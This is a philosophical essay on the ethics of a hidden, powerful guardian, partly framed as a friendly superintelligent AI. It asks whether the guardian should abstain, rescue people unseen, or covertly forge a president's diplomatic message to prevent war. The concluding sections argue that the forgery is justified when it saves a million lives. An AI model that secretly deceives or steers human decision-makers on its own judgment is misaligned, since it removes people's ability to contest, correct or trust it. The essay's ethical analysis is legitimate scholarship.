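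James Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979) that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, even for ordinary people who could give to famine relief. Someone who rejects that claim can still accept it for a guardian that could save everyone with almost no sacrifice. Foot, whose view Rachels opposed, agreed that leaving a child to drown in a bathtub is ordinarily no less bad than drowning him, because charity and a special duty of care both require the rescue. A guardian that has taken on the role of protector may have a similar duty.

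A guardian that is the only one able to help also loses some excuses that people have when many could help, such as that someone else should do it or that they have done their share. Its inaction is still not killing, just as someone who owns the only fire hose in town and doesn't use it has not started the fire. But if the guardian keeps other helpers away, it is responsible for being the only one left.

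A guardian can foresee deaths in an epidemic without wanting anyone to die. Foot imagined people who refuse to feed a beggar because they need bodies for medical research. They only let him die, but they aim at his death, and she thought we would presumably see this as breaking the duty not to harm him. A watcher that lets the epidemic run so that it can record how a civilization collapses similarly needs the disaster. A watcher that stands by out of respect for human independence does not need it, and would be glad if a doctor stopped the virus.

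### Room for human choice

Even if rescuing people takes the guardian almost no effort, it may have serious drawbacks for them. If a guardian prevented every harm, people might have nothing important left to decide.

Philosophers of religion have long argued about this because they want to know why a good God would permit evil. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher John Hick described a world in which God prevents all suffering. A murderer's bullet would vanish, and a falling climber would float to the ground. Since nobody could be hurt, nobody would need courage or other people's help. There would also be no science, because the laws of nature would change whenever someone was in danger. Hick thought a world like that would be a poor place for people to develop morally.

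He also thought God had to keep what he called an "epistemic distance", meaning that God's existence can't be obvious. People who were constantly aware of an all-powerful God would not be free to decide how to respond to him. This argument supports hiding but not letting harm happen, because a guardian could stay hidden and still rescue people in ways that looked like luck, as long as it didn't do so too often.

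Hick gives a good reason not to prevent every harm, but it does not justify allowing this epidemic. Parents still face plenty of hard choices in countries where vaccines have made measles deaths rare. The epidemic also prevents the ten million people it kills from making any further choices.

A defender of staying out could answer that the same is true of every disaster, so the guardian would end up preventing them all. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued similarly that there may be no smallest amount of suffering that would serve God's purpose, so any line God draws will be somewhat arbitrary. That is fair, but some arbitrary lines are much better than others. A guardian that let people break their legs and lose their harvests, but stopped epidemics like this one, would leave them plenty to struggle against.

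Hick's reasoning also makes some people's deaths useful to others, because danger is real only if some people die of it. A guardian that lets people die so that the survivors can become braver is using those who die, much like the researchers who let the beggar starve.

The guardian differs from God in two important ways. Hick believed that people continue to develop after death, so those whose lives end in suffering can still benefit. A guardian presumably has no afterlife to offer. But it did not create the virus, whereas God is usually thought to have created the world that viruses come from, so the guardian can more easily say that it only allowed the epidemic.

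### The Paralysis Argument

A guardian might also decline to intervene because it can't predict a rescue's long-term effects. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019; final version 2021), MacAskill and Mogensen show how the doctrine of doing and allowing seems to turn this uncertainty into a reason to do nothing.

MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. If a person has one child in a lifetime of about 26,000 days, an act that slightly changes a total of 26,000 days across people's lives should alter about one conception. MacAskill and Mogensen put the figure at 700,000 days, which seems too high on their own assumptions. The new child will affect other people's lives in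 turn, so over the centuries the drive may cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

Under the doctrine, the deaths you cause by driving outweigh the lives you save. Suppose that driving will cause 1,000 deaths and save 1,000 lives, while staying at home will allow 1,000 deaths and allow 1,000 people to be saved. Count each life saved as +1, whether you save it or allow it to be saved, each death you allow as −1, and each death you cause as −3. Staying at home then scores 0 and driving scores −2,000. A carton of milk can't make up the difference, so the doctrine implies that you should stay at home and do as little as possible.

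The weights are invented, but the result depends only on giving extra weight to causing harm without giving similar weight to causing benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this asymmetry with another case. You have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person save the five, so saving people yourself has no special importance.

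Rescuing the town would disturb the future far more than a drive to the supermarket. Ten million people would survive, and many of them would have children, some of whose descendants would kill people. The doctrine therefore seems to rule out the rescue. MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that someone sealed off from the rest of the world might escape paralysis and be as active as they liked, but a human would first have to travel to a shelter and stock it with food. A perfectly hidden watcher may already be sealed off, so it could follow the doctrine and still be active.

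This is still a poor argument for a prime directive. If it rules out a guardian saving the town, it also rules out the town's own doctors treating their patients and anyone enforcing a quarantine. MacAskill and Mogensen consider inaction an absurd conclusion, and present it as a reason to doubt the usual belief that doing harm is especially hard to justify.

They also describe a way to escape paralysis while keeping that belief. An act intended to improve the very long-term future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, could have benefits large enough to weigh against its unforeseen harms. A human could escape paralysis this way only by devoting almost everything they do to the distant future, but a protector that worked full time for humanity's long-term good would already be doing so. The argument is therefore compatible with both a sealed-off watcher and a tireless protector,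 and gives no reason to prefer the watcher.

Defenders of the doctrine have tried to limit it so that it does not lead to paralysis. The philosopher James Lenman holds that we should ordinarily ignore consequences that even a very conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single cutoff for ignoring risks works, because a risk small enough to ignore when it threatens one person may be too large when it threatens a million. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, suggests that the doctrine uses a narrower idea of causing. In its example, the writer's parents caused his birth by marrying, but his mother's schoolteacher did not, even though he would not exist without the teacher.

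Unruh (2023) offers a more promising limit in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. On this view, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the behavior, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's one-sentence summary seems to state this condition backward.) Driving over the man trapped on the road raises his risk. A drive to the supermarket may eventually lead to someone's death, but it is just as likely to save that person, so it does not raise anyone's risk in the long run.

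MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated a similar reply and answered it with the example of a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Buying the ambulance would give everyone in town a better chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong. A defender of the limit could say that the wrong happens later, when the ambulance drives at a particular pedestrian and raises that person's risk. This fits Kamm's view that machines can violate a victim's moral status.

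If Unruh's limit is right, the doctrine gives the guardian no reason to let the epidemic happen. Killing the bat greatly lowers the risk to everyone in the town and does not predictably raise anyone else's. A guardian that could see further ahead might know that a survivor's grandson would start a war. It would then have to weigh that harm, and the Paralysis Argument would no longer apply, because it depends on ignorance. But a guardian with that much foresight could probably save the town and also prevent the war.

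## Whether secret steering is morally worse than staying out

A guardian that decides to prevent a war still has to choose how. Suppose a president has made a neighboring country a final offer and will attack in the morning if it refuses. Her ambassador sends a message that the neighbor has refused. One guardian reads the message and lets it through, and the war kills a million people. Another guardian changes a sentence so that the message says the neighbor wants another week. The president waits, talks resume, and the war never starts.

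Only one of these guardians saves anybody, so comparing them can't show whether the method itself is wrong. We need to compare it with other secret rescues that save as many people. A third guardian could flood the mountain road the army has to use, so that talks resume while the soldiers wait for the water to fall. A fourth could notice an asteroid that would kill a million people and divert it before any astronomer sees it. If altering the message is worse than diverting the asteroid, the reason can't be the outcome or the secrecy alone.

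### Deceiving the president

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that this person will believe it. On a common definition, making a statement includes intending your audience to realize that you meant those words, but the guardian intends the president to think that the ambassador wrote the altered sentence. Strictly speaking, then, the guardian has forged a message rather than told a lie, but it has misled the president just as badly.

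The guardian could avoid writing anything false by holding back the real message for a week, or by letting through only a true remark that some of the neighbor's ministers want peace. Holding back the message is not a lie on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. Philosophers call the misleading but true remark a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary went out with her former boyfriend last night, but when John asks whether she has seen him this week, she truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks. Neither tactic is a lie, but both work only by giving the president a false idea of the neighbor's answer.

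The flood deceives her much less. She correctly believes that the road is under water and is wrong only about the cause. Diverting an asteroid that nobody has seen gives people no false beliefs about asteroids. If astronomers had already calculated that the asteroid would hit the Earth, though, they would look for a natural reason why it missed, and might publish a wrong one.

### What counts as manipulation

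Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A hidden guardian has little direct use for pressure, because nagging and emotional blackmail work only on people who notice them.

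In the first group, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of. The altered message fits this definition. Taken literally, the definition also covers diverting the asteroid, since a million people go to work the next day without knowing why they can. Alan Strudler separates the two cases better with a narrower condition, that someone's behavior is changed through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. The president waits only because she doesn't know about the forgery. The flooded road would stop her tanks even if she knew who had flooded it, and the asteroid would miss no matter what anyone knew.

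Robert Noggle proposed a trickery account of manipulation in 1996. He described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by making a belief false or a fear excessive. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that peer pressure seems manipulative even when it fools nobody. In 2025 Noggle offered a broader account, in which manipulation works by causing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or feeling, or a choice against the person's own better judgment.

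Suppose instead that the neighbor really did ask for another week, but the ambassador's translator got it wrong. The guardian secretly corrects the translation, which alters a message but prevents a war by removing a mistake. This is manipulation if manipulation is hidden influence, but not on either of Noggle's accounts. Noggle's answer seems better, since the president would probably be grateful for the correction, though she might want to know who was reading her messages.

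Whether the guardian acts on minds or on objects matters less than it seems. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man tricked the officer, but he changed the psychiatrist's situation, much as the flood changes the president's. Some philosophers say he manipulated both people. A guardian could also deceive by moving objects, as Iago does in *Othello* when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Dummy tanks on the neighbor's border could deceive the president as thoroughly as a forged message.

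### Bypassing people's reasons

The altered message works only if the president responds sensibly to what she reads, so it doesn't bypass her reason. It may still be wrong for the reason Massimo Renzo gives. He thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to act for reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. The president is trying to act on the facts, and the guardian uses that effort to lead her away from them. Renzo thinks this uses her as a means even if the guardian is pursuing the president's own goals, because it doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue them.

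A guardian could bypass the president's reason by changing her mind directly. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, discuss an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that monitors everybody's mental states but intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts such as murder and torture. When someone is about to decide on such an act, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the idea, without their noticing. This method would leave every document genuine, but it is harder to defend than the forgery because the president could discover a forged message by calling her ambassador, whereas she has no independent record of her own intentions to check.

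Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would restrict freedom, but they think a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that secretly removing people's options wrongs them even if they never find out. He imagines seriously ill people who keep enough painkillers to end their lives if they need to, and a machine that swaps the pills for sugar. He thinks it would be odd to say they had lost nothing as long as they never took the pills. This objection also applies to the flood, but not to the asteroid. It is weaker for the president than for the patients, because the patients lost a choice about their own lives, while she lost the chance to start a war that would kill a million other people.

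Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is a special kind of wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Even so, altering the message would be worse than deflecting the asteroid. Deflecting the asteroid infringes no one's rights, but a government presumably has a right to receive its ambassador's reports unaltered.

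### Credit and blame

The president would have attacked if she had read what the ambassador really wrote, so she deserves less credit for her patience than historians may give her. The ambassador may fare worse. When he insists that he never mentioned another week, she may conclude that he is lying and dismiss him. Only the guardian could clear his name, and it would have to reveal itself to do so.

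A guardian that merely stands ready to act takes no credit from anyone. Persson and Savulescu adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They imagine a mechanism in your brain that would force you to choose rightly if you were about to choose wrongly. If you choose rightly by yourself, the mechanism does nothing, and you seem to deserve as much praise as someone without it. So if the president decides for herself to wait, the peace is her achievement, even if the guardian had a forged message ready. But people who later learned of the guardian couldn't tell which leaders had needed its help, and might doubt every wise decision in their history.

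*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that a guardian that only blocks actions also leaves people's motives alone. After the flood, the president may still want her war, and the guardian may have to flood the road again. The asteroid case leaves no bad motive behind, and nobody gets credit for saving the world because nobody thinks they saved it.

### Power that the guardian never uses

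The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a theory of freedom on which even the guardian that stayed out has done people some wrong. Pettit holds that freedom is the absence of domination, at least in choices important for living well, such as where to live or whom to associate with. His example of domination is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but doesn't mind what she says, so that she can speak out only because the employer lets her.

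Pettit counts deception as interference, so the guardian that alters the message both interferes with the president and dominates her. The guardian that lets the real message through doesn't interfere, but it still dominates her because it could have. Covert steering and hidden abstaining therefore both involve domination, and so does only diverting asteroids if the guardian could also rewrite messages. A watcher would avoid domination only if it had no power to interfere, for example if all it could do was look through a telescope.

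A protector's good intentions don't remove the fault in secret steering. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligent machine that wishes us well. He argues that we could be free under its power only if we could contest and ultimately resist its decisions, and that otherwise we would be like a kind owner's pets. A hidden guardian is worse in this respect than an open one, because people can't contest decisions they don't know about.

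Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, objects instead to one person ranking as another's inferior. Kolodny thinks this happens only if those involved experience it in some way, so a hidden guardian could dominate people without making them its inferiors. He also limits the complaint to relations between individual humans. If we extended it to guardians, people might be better off not knowing they had one.

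Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, as would a God who never intervened but could. But Luck denies that we should want to be completely free. He imagines future humans so attached to luxury that they plan to attack every civilization that might threaten it. He argues that a machine that could stop them would be better than one that could never act against their wishes, and he says the same of a benevolent alien civilization that holds back unless interfering is right. This is a good reason to accept some domination, but only by a guardian that acts for the right reasons, and people who don't know they have a guardian can't check its reasons.

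### The liberal reply

Many liberals think of freedom as having options that other people don't block. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, argues that this view explains most of what Pettit finds wrong with domination. He measures freedom by the combinations of options that a person can take. A slave may be able to disobey or to go unpunished, but not both, so the master removes that combination even on a day when he punishes nobody.

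According to Kramer, power that its owner will almost certainly never use takes away no significant freedom. He imagines a recluse who is strong enough to dominate the neighbors but firmly unwilling to. The neighbors don't have to adjust their behavior to suit the recluse, so they are hardly less free than if the recluse were weak. A guardian that has resolved never to act is in much the same position as the recluse.

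On Kramer's liberal view of freedom, people are unfree to do something if another's readiness to act would prevent it, whether or not they try. A guardian ready to stop every war would therefore make leaders unfree to start one, even in a century when none of them wanted to. This distinguishes it from a guardian that stays out, but the liberal view doesn't clearly favor staying out. A war that kills a million people takes away all their options, so preventing it may leave people with more freedom overall.

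On this view, how free people are depends partly on what the powerful will probably do. Goldwater reports that Kramer and another liberal, Ian Carter, concede this point about slaves and their masters. If a guardian has a 0.1 percent chance per century of giving up its policy of staying out, it takes almost no freedom from someone who lives for 80 years. Pettit would answer that this person still lives as they like only with the guardian's permission.

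Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's kind of freedom can't exist, because citizens with enough power to resist their government also have enough to dominate any one of themselves. If so, everyone is dominated anyway, and having a guardian is less unusual than it sounds. Pettit replies to a similar argument that people who might band together are not yet an agent with power over anyone. That reply doesn't excuse a guardian, because a guardian is already a single agent.

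### Weighing a million lives

The simplest argument for altering the message is that it saves a million people. Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. One can hold that manipulation always counts against an act but that saving many lives can outweigh it. Someone who prefers the guardian that lets the war start would have to think that deceiving one president is worse than a million deaths.

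Persson and Savulescu find it strange that people who are comfortable with an all-powerful God object to the God Machine. God and the machine both know everyone's thoughts, but only the machine stops people from torturing children. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson as saying that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. It also quotes Bronstein, who doubts the result is worth such a large-scale loss of autonomy. That doubt applies more strongly to a machine that monitors every mind than to one altered message.

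The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks of manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard to influence other people. The opposite vice is trying too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. A guardian that rewrote everyone's mail for their own good would be manipulative in this sense, while the guardian that let the war start has the opposite vice.

The forgery might also backfire. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the president discovers it, blames the neighbor and starts a war that kills three million people. The expected number of deaths is then 150,000, still far fewer than the million from the original war. Staying out would lead to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of discovery were above one in three.

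But saving lives can justify manipulation only if there is no better way to do it. An interrogator who could get the terrorist to talk by honest means ought to do so. A powerful guardian will usually have alternatives, such as flooding the road or telling the president openly what the war would do. Its power makes the forgery harder to excuse, but it would be even harder to excuse letting the war start.

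One good result does not show that a policy of steering is safe. Harris points out that a God Machine would have to think for itself. It might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without them. If the machine were hidden, nobody could tell it that it had made a mistake.

### How staying out can deceive

How honest the guardian that let the war start seems depends on how it stays hidden. If it is just too far away to see, people who think they are alone have drawn that conclusion themselves. If it works to stay unseen, it is harder to call honest. Some writers define lying broadly enough to include withholding information in order to deceive. Philosophers also disagree about whether deceiving people requires giving them false beliefs or can mean just keeping true ones from them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia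 of Philosophy (2008). A guardian that painted itself black would only be keeping a true belief from people. If it erased itself from an astronomer's photograph, she would falsely believe that a patch of sky was empty. A guardian that did this for centuries could deceive far more people than one that altered a single message.

Silence can be a lie. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Meza didn't raise his hand or speak when the court asked questions. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury. But silence is a lie only if people have already agreed on what it means. If humans broadcast an invitation and announced that they would take silence to mean nobody was there, a guardian that ignored it would not be lying, because it never agreed to those terms, though it would still know what false conclusion they were going to draw.

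### After the first intervention

Suppose that three years after the guardian altered the message, the same president prepares to attack a different country, and this time the guardian lets her. If it had always stayed out, it could defend its inaction by citing a single rule. Now it has to explain why it stopped one war and not the other. The victims of the second war can complain both that it failed to help them and that it treated them unfairly.

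The forged message may also have helped to cause the second war. Without it, the first war might have destroyed the president's army or driven her from office. The message may also have taught her that other countries give way when she threatens them, which was not true of the first neighbor. If so, the guardian is like the woman with the poisoned teapot, whose own earlier act gives her a stronger duty to step in than a bystander has.

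The guardian also can't undo its influence by withdrawing. Preventing a war changes who meets and has children, and after a century or two, hardly anyone alive may be someone who would have been born if the guardian had let the real message through. Leaving people alone from then on is a decision about how to continue a project it has already begun. Diverting the asteroid also changes who is born, but it doesn't teach leaders something false about their neighbors.

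Persson and Savulescu face a similar problem in deciding what the God Machine should allow. They would have it always prevent the killing and torture of innocent people and never prevent certain other acts. In borderline cases, the argument for prevention would grow stronger if the act became more common. They suggest that an elected assembly could review these cases, so that voters would share responsibility for what the machine permitted. A hidden guardian would have to decide every case alone and would be solely responsible for what it permitted.

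### Comparing the three policies

The table compares a guardian that secretly lets the war start, one that diverts the asteroid unseen, and one that alters the message.

| View | Hidden abstaining | Unseen rescue | Covert steering of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of lying | No lie | No lie | A forgery, though perhaps not a lie |
| Broad view of deception | Deceives if it works to stay unseen | Deceives if it works to stay unseen | Also deceives the president about the neighbor |
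| Manipulation as hidden influence | None | Only if any unseen effect on people counts | Manipulates |
| Noggle's mistake account | None | None | Manipulates |
| Renzo's account | None | None | Turns the president's judgment against her |
| Pettit on domination | Dominates | Dominates | Dominates and interferes |
| Kramer on options | Takes almost none if it will never act | Takes none and preserves a million people's | Takes some from the president and preserves a million people's |
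| Lives | A million people die | A million people live | A million people live |

Only the loosest definition of manipulation gives any reason to prefer staying hidden and doing nothing over the unseen rescue, and it is a very weak reason to let a million people die. Choosing between doing nothing and altering the message is harder, because most of these theories can be used to tell whether an act wrongs someone, but not how seriously. A million deaths outweigh the wrong done to the president and her ambassador on any plausible measure. But if the forgery had only won her country a slightly better trade treaty, the guardian should have left the message alone.
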